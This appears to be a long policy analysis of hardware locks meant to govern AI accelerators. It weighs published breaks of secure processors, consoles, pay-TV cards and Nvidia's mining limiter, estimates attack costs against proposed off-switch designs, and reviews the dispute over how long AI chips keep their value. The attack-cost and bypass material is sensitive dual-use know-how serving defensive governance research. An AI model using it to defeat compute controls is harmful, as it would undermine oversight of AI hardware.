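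A chip's age when an attack is published can be much greater than the time the attack took to develop. The third-generation Xeon was four and a half years old when WireTap appeared, but Intel had acknowledged about four years earlier, in a 2021 publication, that its memory encryption gave only limited protection against physical attack. The delay may simply reflect how few people tried to exploit the weakness. Disclosing an attack to the manufacturer before publication adds more time. The GPUBreach team told Nvidia about its findings on 11 November 2025, according to CyberInsider's *New GPUBreach attack achieves root access via memory corruption*, ahead of a presentation at a 2026 conference.

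Publication dates don't set a lower limit on how long a state would need to break a chip. An intelligence agency that broke the same processors in 2022 would have had good reason to keep it secret. It could also have started before launch with stolen designs, or assigned fifty engineers to a problem that occupied six academics.

The published record may also make hardware look easier to break than it is. University teams publish successes and rarely report that they spent two years on a chip and failed to break it. They also choose targets that they can afford and have some hope of breaking. Every interposer attack discussed here succeeded against a system whose maker had excluded such attacks from its threat model. Smartcard laboratories are a better guide to how long a lock would last if its designers had set out to resist a hostile owner, though they seldom test for longer than a few months.

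### Whether one broken chip opens the rest

Ansari divides attackers into three tiers. Companies that want to avoid licence fees or reporting would mostly look for flaws in firmware or in the logic that checks licences. Well-funded private groups in permissive countries could also use physical methods with commercially available tools, such as measuring a chip's power use or disturbing its supply voltage. States could open chips, probe their wiring and edit their circuits. Ansari does not estimate how long attacks in any tier would take. He doubts that the states' methods, which work on one chip at a time, would scale.

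Physical work on a chip scales only if it gives the attacker something that works on other chips. Editing a circuit unlocks a single chip, but a secret or a logical flaw may unlock every chip that shares it, in which case the expensive laboratory work is needed only once. ENISA's scoring reflects this. If the first attack reveals a master key common to all cards, repeating the attack earns no points, because the instructions for the next attacker already contain the key.

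TEE.fail provides two examples. With the Intel key it extracted from one processor, the team could sign false reports for any number of machines. In a second experiment, the team attacked one computer belonging to Secret, a blockchain network that uses protected processors to keep its contracts private. All the computers that validate the network's transactions share a master key, so the attack exposed the confidential contracts of the whole network.

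Ansari's scepticism about chip-by-chip attacks is therefore convincing only for locks without a common secret or a common flaw. Giving each chip its own key removes the common secret, but one extracted key may still be enough to cheat if the verifier can't tell which machine is using it. Chuang and colleagues report that some networks have responded by accepting only processors known to be in physically secure places. That works for a cloud customer, but it would be circular for a location check, because the regulator would have to know where the chip is before trusting its report of where it is.

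### How Petrie's off-switch raises the cost

Petrie's proposed off-switch puts thousands of small security blocks in each accelerator and is meant to leave nothing in them worth extracting. Each block keeps a usage allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on and, once refilled, falls with every operation. To refill it, the block generates a new random number and sends it out. The authoriser signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature with a public key built into its wiring. An attacker gains nothing by reading out the public key, and can't reuse an old licence because it doesn't match the new random number. When the allowance is zero, the block stops a small but necessary piece of the chip's work, such as routing data left or right.

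Suppose a chip has 10,000 blocks, an attacker must disable 5,000 of them by editing circuits, and each edit takes ten minutes. These numbers are illustrative, not Petrie's. One machine would need about 35 days per chip, and a hundred machines working without pause would need about nine and a half years for 10,000 chips. The edits would also have to be nearly perfect, because if one in a thousand ruined the chip, fewer than one chip in a hundred would survive all 5,000. Petrie adds that most common circuit-editing tools can't resolve features as small as those on current accelerators, and that designers could place the security transistors right beside the logic they control, so that a slip would destroy both.

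Using thousands of identical blocks adds far more to the cost of rolling out an attack than to the time needed to develop it. Petrie's proposed mixture of block designs would lengthen development too, because attackers would have to break each design separately. No arrangement of blocks would help if someone stole the authoriser's private key, because the thief could sign unlimited valid licences. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign together and using different keys for different batches of chips.

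### Estimates of the time, and tools that shorten it

Petrie estimates the time needed for one attack, on a variant of the block that uses no cryptography. He proposes this variant as a supplement in case someone breaks the cryptographic ones. Each block holds 10,000 secret bits that the authoriser also knows, and each monthly licence must contain 50 of them, chosen at random. He allows for about 100 licences over five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 bits to an owner who kept them all. The owner would then know about 25 of the 50 bits in the next licence and would have to guess the rest, which takes up to 2^25, or about 34 million, guesses. With a built-in delay of one second per guess, trying them all would take about a year.

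The protection gets weaker as the chip gets older. At the same rate and on the same worst-case assumption, the owner would know 7,000 bits after seven years. About 15 bits of each licence would still be unknown, and trying every combination would take around nine hours. A larger store of secret bits would fix this cheaply, but the designer has to choose its size before anyone knows how long the chips will stay in use. An owner who can't buy replacements may use them for longer than Petrie's five years.

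The calculation covers only guessing, not how long a skilled team would need to find a flaw that makes guessing unnecessary. The attacks on the server processors succeeded by exploiting such flaws.

Automation could shorten that search. Ansari cites research in which automated tools examined protected areas in small microcontrollers and rediscovered flaws that people had previously found only by hand. Finding a known type of flaw in a small device is much easier than finding a new one in an accelerator with 80 billion transistors. Still, the result is relevant to the steps that take an outsider the most time, which are reading undocumented firmware and checking its logic for mistakes. Software helps less with lab work, where someone still has to open the chip, take measurements and start again when a sample fails. If AI tools improve mainly at analyzing firmware, people will find firmware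 flaws sooner, but attacks that require editing each chip will stay slow.

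## Case histories: locked devices that were broken years after launch

Certification laboratories stop testing a device after a few months, but its owners can keep attacking it for as long as they like. Makers of graphics cards, game consoles, phones and pay-television cards have all sold hardware that was locked against its owners. The table shows how long after each device went on sale someone announced a break.

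| Device and lock | On sale | Break | Time between | What the break was still worth | Designs it covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 3060 graphics card, limit on cryptocurrency mining | 25 February 2021 | Partial: 15 August 2021. Full: 7 May 2022 | Under 6 months; just over 14 months | Four months of Ethereum mining after the full break | Nearly all limited cards of one generation |
| Nintendo Switch, start-up lock | March 2017 | April 2018 | 13 months | Seven more years as Nintendo's main console | Several Nvidia Tegra processors |
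| PlayStation 3, check on approved software | November 2006 | December 2010 | 4 years | Almost three years until the successor | All consoles sold by then |
| Xbox One, check on approved software | November 2013 | 2026 | More than 12 years | Little, since the successor was over five years old | The Xbox One |
| Apple iPhones, start-up lock (the checkm8 flaw) | October 2011 to November 2017 | September 2019 | Under 2 years to almost 8 | Years of use in the newest phones | Seven generations of Apple chips |
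| Infineon security chips (the EUCLEAK flaw) | From about 2010 | September 2024 | About 14 years | Secret keys in products still in daily use | Many products over 14 years |

An average of these times would mean little, because a device enters such a table only when someone breaks it and publishes the break. Locks that still hold are missing, as the Xbox One would have been from a list made in 2025. Anderson's textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* describes a rare published example of a failed attack. From 2000 to 2005, Anderson and his students attacked the IBM 4758, a sealed module in which banks kept their keys. They never found a way through its hardware, but they did find flaws in the commands its banking software accepted.

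These case histories also omit breaks that stayed secret. Pirates reveal a break when they sell forged cards, but a government that unlocks its own accelerators would not reveal the break this way because it has nothing to sell.

### The limit on mining with gaming cards

Until September 2022, the Ethereum network paid cryptocurrency miners in coins for having computers repeat a calculation that gaming GPUs did well. By early 2021, miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to find any. Nvidia responded with a mining limiter, which Wuebbling (2021) announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*. The driver software for the new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. Nvidia also launched a separate line of processors for miners, which gave them a legal alternative to breaking the limiter.

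Nvidia caused the first failure by mistake. Within three weeks of the launch, it gave developers and Windows testers a driver that lacked part of the limiting code (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). The cards accepted the driver because it carried Nvidia's genuine signature. Nvidia withdrew it, but it had no expiry date, so anyone with a copy could keep using it. Smith estimated that an unrestricted RTX 3060 could earn about $5 a day in profit. The damage was limited because the driver ran only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and some of the driver's other checks for mining still worked.

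In May 2021, Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Cards that people already owned kept their full speed, as Wuebbling explained in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. The new cards also did not work with older drivers that had no limiter, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*.

Less than three months after these cards began shipping, a mining program called NBMiner raised their speed from 50% to almost 70% of the unrestricted rate, as TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021) reports. Another program, T-Rex, used the remaining 30% to mine a second currency at the same time.

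NiceHash, a mining software company, announced a full break of the limiter on 7 May 2022, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). In a test described in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*, an RTX 3080 Ti made 108 to 110 million attempts at the mining calculation per second, up from 77 million under the limiter. The software ran only on Windows at first, so operators of large Linux farms had to wait. It also failed on two newer models with a third version of the limiter, but NiceHash soon restored 90% of their speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

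Ethereum stopped paying miners on 15 September 2022, 131 days after NiceHash's announcement. The change, known as the Merge, replaced mining with a system in which holders of the currency confirm transactions and put their own coins at risk. Many miners switched to other currencies, but these couldn't support so much extra computing power. An industry executive estimated in BNN Bloomberg (2022) that even the best operators mining Ethereum Classic, an older offshoot, had gross margins of minus 30% to minus 40%. The Block's *GPU miners left searching for profit post Merge* (2022) gives an estimate that as many as 20% to 30% of miners shut down.

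The full break came too late to add much profit. Tom's Hardware put the profit from an RTX 3080 Ti at about $3.50 a day, so a new card would have taken almost a year to pay for itself. If that profit had held, the card would have earned about $460 between the full break and the Merge. But the card could already mine at about 70% of full speed before the full break, so if profit rose in line with speed, the full break added only about $140 of that.

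The limiter still prevented less mining than the date of the full break suggests. The RTX 3060 launched almost 19 months before Ethereum mining ended. An owner without the leaked driver could mine at half speed for the first 30% of that time, at about 70% speed for the next 47%, and at full speed for the last 23%. That adds up to about 71% of the mining an unrestricted card could have done, so the limiter prevented only about 29%, even though the full break came more than three-quarters of the way through the period. A calculation based only on the date of the full break would overstate the limiter's effect, because it ignores the partial breaks.

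Many graphics cards had halved in price since the start of 2022, according to PC Gamer's *Reasons to be cheerful*, but a change in one network's rules ended the mining income. AI accelerators are less exposed to such a sudden loss because their owners can switch them to another model or task.

The limiter also differed from an AI licence because it had to distinguish mining from other work, whereas a licence only needs to count use and stop the chip at a limit. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, thinks a licence would probably be simpler to build for this reason. Miners could bypass the limiter by downloading a program, so the case is a poor guide to attacks that require work on every chip.

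### Consoles that fell early and late

Console makers lock their machines so they run only approved software. Attackers include pirates who want free games and hobbyists who want to run their own programs.

In April 2018, thirteen months after the Nintendo Switch launched, the security researcher Kate Temkin and others published a flaw in the start-up code of its main processor, Nvidia's Tegra X1. Manufacturers store this code permanently in the chip, so Nintendo could fix the flaw in consoles it had yet to make but not in the millions it had already sold. Earlier Tegra processors had the same flaw. In the five-year straight-line example, an AI chip broken at that age would still have about 78% of its value.

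The PlayStation 3's security lasted four years. In December 2010, a group called fail0verflow showed that a mistake by Sony had exposed the private key it used to sign approved software. Other people could then sign programs that the consoles would accept as Sony's own. Until Sony withdrew the option in April 2010, owners had been able to install Linux on the console and write programs for it without breaking its security. The group argued that the security had lasted so long because hobbyists had little reason to attack it before then.

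No break of the Xbox One was reported until more than twelve years after its launch. Hackers had broken Microsoft's two earlier consoles much sooner, so the Xbox One is good evidence that a redesign can delay attackers for a long time. But from 2016, Microsoft also gave hobbyists an alternative to breaking the console: for a small fee, they could put an ordinary Xbox One into a developer mode and run their own software. Nobody can say how much of the delay was due to the design and how much to the developer mode.

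A regulator could copy Microsoft's approach by letting governed chips do harmless work without a licence. Fewer people would then have a reason to attack the lock and perhaps publish what they found. An owner who wants the chips for work the regulator forbids would still have the same reason to attack it.

### Pay-television cards

Satellite broadcasters gave each subscriber a smartcard that computed the keys for the channels they had paid for. The signal covered most of Europe, but the broadcasters had usually bought film rights for only one or two countries and couldn't sell cards elsewhere. Anderson recalls that viewers across Europe watched *Star Trek* on British satellite channels for years until encryption shut them out in 1993. Viewers in Germany couldn't buy access legally at any price, and many computing and engineering students there began looking for weaknesses in the cards. They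 were in much the same position as a chip owner who can't get a license from any regulator.

The cards often shared one secret key, so a single successful attack let pirates make any number of forgeries. Selling the forgeries was legal in some countries, including Canada until 2002.

However, the operators could respond quickly because cards were cheap to replace. They also stored spare keys and algorithms on each card. When forgeries appeared, an operator switched the genuine cards to a spare by satellite, without having to replace them. The forged cards then stopped working until the pirates repeated the attack. This defence failed when attackers learned to read a card's entire memory, including the spares.

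The operators then added dedicated encryption circuits. By the late 1990s, some pirates were paying commercial laboratories to reconstruct these circuits from the chips. They could afford this because they could spread the cost over every forged card they sold. Anderson says a focused ion beam rents for about a hundred dollars an hour. At that rate, 5,000 ten-minute edits, the number assumed earlier for one accelerator with Petrie's off-switch, would cost about $83,000. That is well over the $30,000 assumed for a new chip, and the attacker would have to pay it again for every chip.

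### How much the week of a break matters for games

William Volckmann, a research associate at the University of North Carolina, directly measured how a game's revenue changes when its copy protection is broken. His paper, *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, published in *Entertainment Computing*, examines Denuvo, a program that publishers add to games to prevent copying. It covers 86 protected games released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*.

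Crackers break the protection on some games within days but take much longer with others. Volckmann, quoted by TweakTown, says he uses the randomness in this timing. If chance largely determines which games are cracked early, then the earnings of games still protected in a given week are roughly what the cracked ones would have earned without the crack. He used Steam user reviews and player counts as stand-ins for sales, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*.

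Volckmann estimated that a crack in the first week cost a publisher about 20% of revenue and a crack after six weeks about 5%. After twelve weeks, a game earns so little that a crack makes almost no difference, according to heise online's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long*. Volckmann concludes that publishers could then remove the protection at little cost, and might even win over customers who dislike it. Slashdot gives a mean loss of 19%, but heise online gives a mean of 15% and a median of 20% for the first twelve weeks.

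The estimates depend on the timing of cracks being close to random. If crackers target the most popular games first, the games cracked early would differ from the rest in ways that also affect their sales. Reviews and player counts may also track sales less closely in some weeks than in others.

An AI chip is worth the most when it is new, just as a game earns its publisher the most soon after release, but the chip's value declines far more slowly. The cost of a crack to the publisher fell by three-quarters in about five weeks, whereas an accelerator that loses 30% of its remaining value each year takes almost four years to lose three-quarters of it. A chip's lock may therefore need to last many years, compared with three months for a game's.

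The study also measures the publisher's losses rather than the pirate's gains. Someone who downloads a cracked game in its second year still gets the whole game for free, but the publisher loses little because few people would have bought it by then. Measuring lost sales would suit a chipmaker that locks extra features in order to sell them. But a regulator wants to prevent certain uses of the chip, and an old chip that trains a forbidden model does the same harm whether or not anyone would have paid for a licence.

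### Whether attackers have to start again

In September 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, a flaw in the permanent start-up code of every iPhone model from the 4S of 2011 to the X of 2017. Anyone who knew of the flaw did not have to start again with each new model, because Apple had unknowingly kept the flawed code. The oldest of these phones were almost eight years old and the newest less than two, so the same research opened devices that were nearly worthless and others that had years of use ahead.

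Apple's 2018 chips no longer had the flaw, but the fix may have made older phones less safe. The researcher reported finding the flaw by studying Apple's fix to related code that year, and thought others had probably done the same. A chipmaker that fixes a flaw in its next generation of chips faces this risk for as long as the previous generation stays in use.

The flaw behind EUCLEAK went unnoticed even longer, for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels of the Common Criteria. Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security laboratory, published the attack in September 2024. The flaw was in software that Infineon, a German manufacturer, supplies with its security chips, including the ones in many of the small hardware keys that people use to log in to websites. Knowing the flaw spares an attacker the research on a new product, but because EUCLEAK doesn't reveal a master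 key, they still have to obtain each device and work on it separately.

Sometimes the method of attack, rather than the flaw, carries over to newer devices. In 1998, the cryptographer Paul Kocher announced an efficient way to extract a chip's keys by measuring its power consumption. Anderson writes that all the smartcards on the market were highly vulnerable, and that this held up the industry's development for a couple of years. A new generation of cards from the same period would also have been vulnerable unless its designers had expected this kind of attack.

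Designers have good commercial reasons to reuse old parts. Anderson traces many of the IBM 4758's software flaws to earlier encryption devices it had to stay compatible with. He adds that IBM's later module is much the same, apart from fixes for some of the bugs his group found. AI chipmakers are under similar pressure, because customers want new accelerators to run their existing software.

Attackers need far fewer chips to break even if their experience carries over to the next generation. In the five-year example, a three-year project that costs $50 million needs 4,545 chips to break even. If the next generation takes one year to break and costs a third as much, its chips will still have 80% of their value, and about 725 are enough. Even if the second break also costs $50 million, the shorter delay alone reduces the number to about 2,170.

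### Which flaws an update can fix

The manufacturer can send out updates to repair drivers, firmware and other code that the chip loads after it starts. It can't use them to change circuits or permanent start-up code. The Switch and iPhone flaws are in that start-up code, so they will last as long as the devices do. When a signing key leaks, the manufacturer may be able to cancel it. Petrie quotes Nvidia's documentation for the H100, which mentions this ability.

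A repair helps only if the owner installs it. After NiceHash's release, Tom's Hardware pointed out that miners could keep their current drivers. Petrie's firmware design prevents owners from going back to an older release. The chip records the lowest firmware version it will accept in a counter that can only go up, but the counter rises only when the owner updates. One flawed release could therefore stay exploitable indefinitely on any chip that still accepts it.

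Petrie suggests that governments could require updates by law or make them a condition of easier approval for future chip purchases, and that manufacturers could refuse warranty service to owners who don't update. The chip would sign a report to prove that its counter had gone up. A cloud company would have good reason to comply, but a smuggler doesn't expect warranty service or export approval.

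### Licences that force updates

Expiring licences could put pressure on such owners too. Petrie and Aarne's proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, describes how a chip's next licence could depend on evidence that its owner had kept to the agreed uses. A regulator could likewise refuse to license any chip without proof that it had the latest firmware. With monthly licences, a chip whose lock still worked would stop running unless its owner installed each firmware repair within about a month.

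Under flexHEG, the chip would accept an update only if enough members of a predetermined group of stakeholders had authorised it. This would prevent one government from secretly adding restrictions, but it could delay an urgent fix if rival states had to approve it first. During the delay, attackers could study the proposed fix, as axi0mX studied Apple's.

Owners could also delay updates by saving up licences, so Petrie suggests issuing new ones only when a chip reports that it has used the old ones. The chip's memory may also limit how short each licence can be. Recording each licence in memory that can't be reset is one way to stop owners from reusing it, but Petrie thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds of bits to spare for this. If each licence takes one bit, 60 bits are enough for five years of monthly licences. With 20 bits, each licence would have to last three months, and owners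 could put off a repair for that long. Petrie's alternative is for the chip to request fresh authorisation whenever it starts, which needs no permanent record.

Forced updates and expiry dates don't help once the owner can run the chip without a licence. An owner whose break works on the old firmware can refuse the update and ignore the expiry date. Pay-television operators could make forged cards useless because the cards had to decode a signal that the operators controlled, but an accelerator needs only electricity, cooling and data, which the owner can supply. Forced updates are therefore most useful against firmware flaws that the defender finds before the attacker has a working break, and do little against a slow attack on the circuits themselves.

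### What design diversity adds

Using several different designs can limit the damage from a slow attack even when no repair is possible. NiceHash's first full break of Nvidia's mining limiter did not work on two card models that had the limiter's third version, though they were broken soon afterward. The benefit depends on how much of the first break attackers can reuse on the other designs.

An attacker who owns 100,000 accelerators in ten equally common variants would have 10,000 of each. In the five-year example, each group of 10,000 is worth $110 million to the attacker after three years, net of roll-out costs. If each break costs $50 million, attacking all ten variants from scratch would be profitable, provided the attacker could find ten capable teams to work at the same time. With more than about 22 variants, each group would be worth less than the cost of breaking it.

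A shortage of skilled people would make diversity much more effective. If a single team needed three years for each variant, it would finish the second when the chips were six years old and, on the five-year assumption, worthless. The owner would have unlocked only a tenth of the fleet before the chips lost their value. If the team could break each later variant in one year, it would finish the second after four years, when each chip was still worth $6,000, and the third after five years, when the chips were worthless. The owner would still have unlocked only a fifth of the fleet in time. But if all ten variants shared a flaw like checkm8, the first break would unlock every chip while the fleet still had 40% of its value.

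With reconfigurable logic, a manufacturer could also change a chip's design after sale, much as pay-television operators switched their cards to spare algorithms. Pirates defeated those spares by reading them from the cards in advance. A chipmaker could prevent this by sending each new design only when it was needed, but an owner who had already broken the chip could refuse it like any other update.

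## Company accounts: the dispute over how long AI chips last

How much a break is worth by the time it is ready depends on how quickly the chips lose value, and the most quoted figures on that come from company accounts. The largest buyers of accelerators mostly spread the cost of their servers over five or six years. If accelerators stay useful for that long, an attack that takes three years still leaves plenty to gain. Since 2025, however, several investors and analysts have argued that accelerators stay useful for three years or less, in which case the same attack could gain nothing.

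### How a longer life raises profit

Under straight-line depreciation, a company takes the price of a server, subtracts what it expects to sell the server for at the end of its accounting life, and deducts the result from profit in equal yearly amounts over that life. A $30,000 chip with no expected resale value costs $10,000 a year over a three-year life and $5,000 a year over a six-year life. The part of the price the company has not yet deducted is the chip's book value. After three years, the book value is zero with a three-year life and $15,000 with a six-year life.

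The company has paid $30,000 either way. Choosing six years instead of three raises profit by $5,000 in each of the first three years and lowers it by $5,000 in each of the next three. If the company buys the same number of chips every year, the two effects eventually cancel out.

While purchases are growing, assuming a longer life for servers lowers a company's yearly depreciation. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on servers in one year, $20 billion in the next and $40 billion in the third, and deducts a full year's depreciation in the year of purchase. In the third year, it deducts about $23.3 billion if it assumes a three-year life, but $11.7 billion if it assumes a six-year life. The large cloud companies' purchases are growing. Microsoft increased its yearly spending on property and equipment from $44.5 billion in fiscal 2024 to $115.9 billion in fiscal 2026, while its depreciation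 and similar charges rose from $21.0 billion to $38.5 billion.

### The lives that companies report

Hudson Labs, a service that compiles company filings, quotes the relevant passages from Amazon's and Microsoft's annual reports in *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* and *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years*. Amazon's 2020 change and the useful lives at Alphabet and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, come from SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). Meta's earlier figure comes from Roytburg's *The ‘Big Short’ investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble* (2025). The table's entry for Oracle is the least exact because its source, Cooper's *Hyperscaler depreciation* (2026), an article for the accounting site The Footnotes Analyst, gives a common range for Oracle and the four largest hyperscalers.

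| Company | Earlier server life | Changes since 2020 | Latest server life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Three years | Four from January 2020, five from January 2022, six from January 2024, then five for some equipment from January 2025 | Five to six years (end of 2025) |
| Microsoft | Four years | Six from July 2022 | Two to six years (fiscal 2026) |
| Alphabet | Three to four years | Six by 2023 | Six years (November 2025) |
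| Meta | Four to five years | 5.5 for most servers from January 2025 | 5.5 years (end of 2025) |
| Oracle | Commonly three or four years across the group | Longer, like the rest of the group | Five or six years across the group |
| CoreWeave | – | – | Six years (November 2025) |

In November 2025, SiliconANGLE also gave six years for Amazon, overlooking the cut Amazon had made in January. Amazon's table of asset lives, reproduced by edgar.tools, lists five to six years. Microsoft's range is too wide to be much use, since it covers both a chip that is obsolete after two years and one that lasts six. In 2026, Microsoft also lengthened the accounting life of its data centres and offices from 15 to 25 years, according to CFO Dive, but that change applies to buildings, not chips.

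Most of these extensions came before the boom in AI spending. Amazon attributed its 2022 extension to better hardware, software and data-centre designs, and Microsoft gave similar reasons for its own that year. Both companies' fleets were then mostly ordinary servers, which can host websites and databases for years after faster ones appear. Companies applied the same longer lives to accelerators, which had no track record of their own.

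### Amazon and Meta move in opposite directions

In January 2025, Amazon cut the useful life it assumes for some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* attributes the change to the "increased pace of technology development", particularly in AI and machine learning. The change raised depreciation for 2025 by $1.4 billion and reduced net income by $1.0 billion. Cooper adds that Amazon also recorded about $920 million in charges for equipment it had decided to retire early.

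In the same month, Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers and network equipment to 5.5 years. Meta (2025) told investors to expect about $2.9 billion less depreciation that year. The annual report, as quoted by Hudson Labs, puts the reduction at $2.92 billion and the increase in net income at $2.59 billion. The increase is about 4% of the $60.5 billion Meta earned in 2025.

In measuring the effects, Amazon included equipment it bought during 2025, while Meta counted only equipment in service at the end of 2024. Meta's servers and network assets grew from $68.4 billion to $98.0 billion at cost during 2025, according to edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure*, so the full effect on its profit was probably larger than $2.59 billion.

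Of the two changes, Amazon's is the better evidence about AI hardware, because Amazon accepted lower profits to make it and named AI as the cause. However, Amazon chose a useful life of five years, not three, and only for some of its equipment. It doesn't specify whether accelerators make up most of that equipment. If they do, a large and well-informed owner considered AI's effect on its fleet and still expected the hardware to be useful for two years after a three-year attack.

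### The case for two or three years

Roytburg reports that in September 2025 The Economist estimated how shorter server lives would affect Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Depreciating the servers over three years would reduce the companies' combined pre-tax profits by $26 billion a year, or about 8%, and depreciating them over two years would double that loss. If depreciation kept pace with Nvidia's yearly launches, the companies' market value could fall by as much as $4 trillion. These hypothetical estimates show how much profits and market value depend on the assumed life, but they are not evidence that three years is the right assumption.

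Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the US housing collapse of 2008, went further in November. He called the lengthening of asset lives one of the more common frauds of the modern era. By his estimate, large technology companies would report $176 billion too little depreciation over the three years from 2026 to 2028. Oracle's profits would look 26.9% higher than they should, and Meta's 20.8% higher. According to National Law Review's *Deep Quarry* (2025), Burry thinks the hardware's real economic life is closer to two to three years.

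Burry's total averages nearly $59 billion a year. Jonathan Weil, in a Wall Street Journal column republished by Mint, found that the five companies reported $104 billion of depreciation for 2025. Amortisation, the similar charge for intangible assets such as patents, brought the figure to $146 billion, which analysts expect to rise to $394 billion in 2029. An error as large as Burry claims is therefore possible if he is right about how long the chips last. But his total isn't evidence that the chips have a short life, because he used that short life to calculate it.

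Burry's main argument for the short life is that Nvidia now launches new products every 12 to 18 months. This has the same weakness as O'Gara and colleagues' argument from planned obsolescence, because a launch doesn't take older chips out of service. It can make older chips unprofitable if the new ones do the same work much more cheaply and customers can get enough of them. But Burry may not need the old chips to become useless. Duprey (2026) points out in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* that Burry's claim is about reported earnings and leaves room for older GPUs to keep some commercial value.

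Richard Jarc, an analyst at Uncovered Alpha, gives an even shorter economic life of one to two years. Customers still wanted Nvidia's H100 three years after its release, but Jarc attributes this to a handful of companies that keep demand high by subsidising computing for their users with investors' money. If he is right, the value of old chips could fall suddenly when the money runs out. That would hurt an attacker who hoped to rent out unlocked chips, but not a government that wanted to train its own models.

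The accusation of fraud is harder to defend than the doubt about the useful lives companies assign to their chips. US accounting rules treat a revision to an asset's useful life as a change in an estimate, not the correction of an error, and allow it when new information supports it. Several of the critics also stand to gain if they persuade others. Burry has bet on a fall in Nvidia's share price, and Jim Morrow, a fund manager who told Roytburg that Burry was "spot on", holds no technology shares and would benefit if they became cheaper. This doesn't make them wrong, but none of them has published a record of accelerators becoming worthless after three years.

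### The case for four to six years

In a memo that CNBC reported in November 2025, Nvidia replied to Burry that customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because that matches how long they have seen the chips last and how heavily they use them. Nvidia has an interest in this answer, since customers would pay less for a chip they expected to replace after two years. The argument is also partly circular, because it relies on the customers' accounting lives, which Burry says are too long. The customers' experience of running the chips could show that he is mistaken, but a summary of it in a supplier's memo is weak evidence.

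SiliconANGLE explains why a chip might earn money for six years even if it is at the leading edge for only two. It expects accelerators to train large models in their first two years, run finished models for users who need quick answers in the next two, and do less urgent work, such as processing documents overnight, in the last two. Ordinary servers have gone through a similar sequence, but for accelerators it was still largely a forecast in 2025 because so few were old enough to have completed it. SiliconANGLE also discloses that many of the companies it discusses are its sponsors or clients. It still expects faster innovation to shorten the useful life companies assume from six years to about five. Two of CoreWeave's smaller competitors, Lambda and Nebius, already used five years and four years respectively.

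### The argument in 2026

By September 2026, the debate was no longer about whether the companies were cheating. Cooper isn't persuaded that their estimates are unreasonable. He points out that an accounting life is how long a particular company expects to use an asset, so Amazon and Meta can expect to keep similar servers for different lengths of time and both be right. A company that replaces its servers early should also expect to sell them for more, which reduces the difference in yearly depreciation. If a company assumes too long a life, it will eventually have to report higher charges or a loss on equipment it retires early, as Amazon did.

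That correction may take years to arrive, which is too late for anyone who needs to know what a three-year-old chip is worth today. Cooper also concedes to the critics that companies may well be charging too little depreciation on AI infrastructure in its early years, but he blames the accounting rules, not dishonest managers.

Later that month, Nvidia showed investors a chart on which its chips kept more value than they would under a five-year accelerated depreciation schedule. Accelerated schedules deduct more in the early years, so their values are easy to exceed. One common version deducts 40% of the remaining value each year and leaves about 22% after three years, compared with 40% under the straight-line method. A chip could be worth more than the accelerated schedule implies and still be worth much less than its owner's accounts suggest.

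According to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Warns Nvidia, AI Infrastructure Expansion Mirroring 1960s Computer Leasing Bubble*, Burry objected that the chart's values came from a model of the rent a chip might earn over an assumed physical life of eight years, not from resale prices. He accepted that rents for older chips had steadied or risen, but attributed this to temporary shortages of memory and electricity.

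Burry compared the situation to the computer-leasing boom of the late 1960s. Leasing companies bought IBM mainframes and depreciated them over eight years, while IBM itself used four. The leasing companies were right that the machines would keep working, but rents collapsed when IBM released its next generation, and by 1970 the companies' shares had fallen by about 80%. The comparison is a good warning for someone who lends money against GPUs, but it offers a regulator little reassurance, because the old mainframes could still do all the calculations they had done before. An owner who needed the calculations rather than the rent had lost very little.

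Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar distinction in an October interview quoted in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (Feeley, 2026). He said Meta would probably keep using its GPUs for a while after they were fully depreciated. If he is right, even 5.5 years underestimates how long Meta's chips stay useful. However, he was explaining why Meta owns its data centres, and he had good reason to present its hardware as a lasting asset.

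Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said at the DealBook Summit on 18 November that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer (Rajgopal 2026, *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*). Microsoft used the same reasoning in 2022 to justify a six-year life for its hardware. Software can get more work out of a chip, but much of it would also speed up newer chips, so the old ones would still fall behind.

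A year earlier, Nadella had sounded more worried about ageing hardware. When an interviewer asked why Microsoft had paused some data-centre construction, he said one aim was to avoid getting stuck with old equipment, according to eWeek's *Satya Nadella Debates the Future of Microsoft (and AI)*. The two remarks are compatible, since a company may not want to fill its buildings with a single generation of chips but may still make good use of those it has. But they suggest Microsoft, too, expects to prefer newer chips when it can get them.

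Software improvements would also help an attacker, though perhaps less. An owner whose break works only on old firmware has to refuse updates and might miss improvements that depend on them. The owner could still use better programs for training and running models on the old firmware.

Rajgopal, who writes about corporate accounting, finds both sides' arguments too simple. He thinks the fact that old chips still work doesn't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment is profitable. Conversely, even if a company's accounts are wrong and its investment loses money, an unlocked chip may still be valuable to an attacker.

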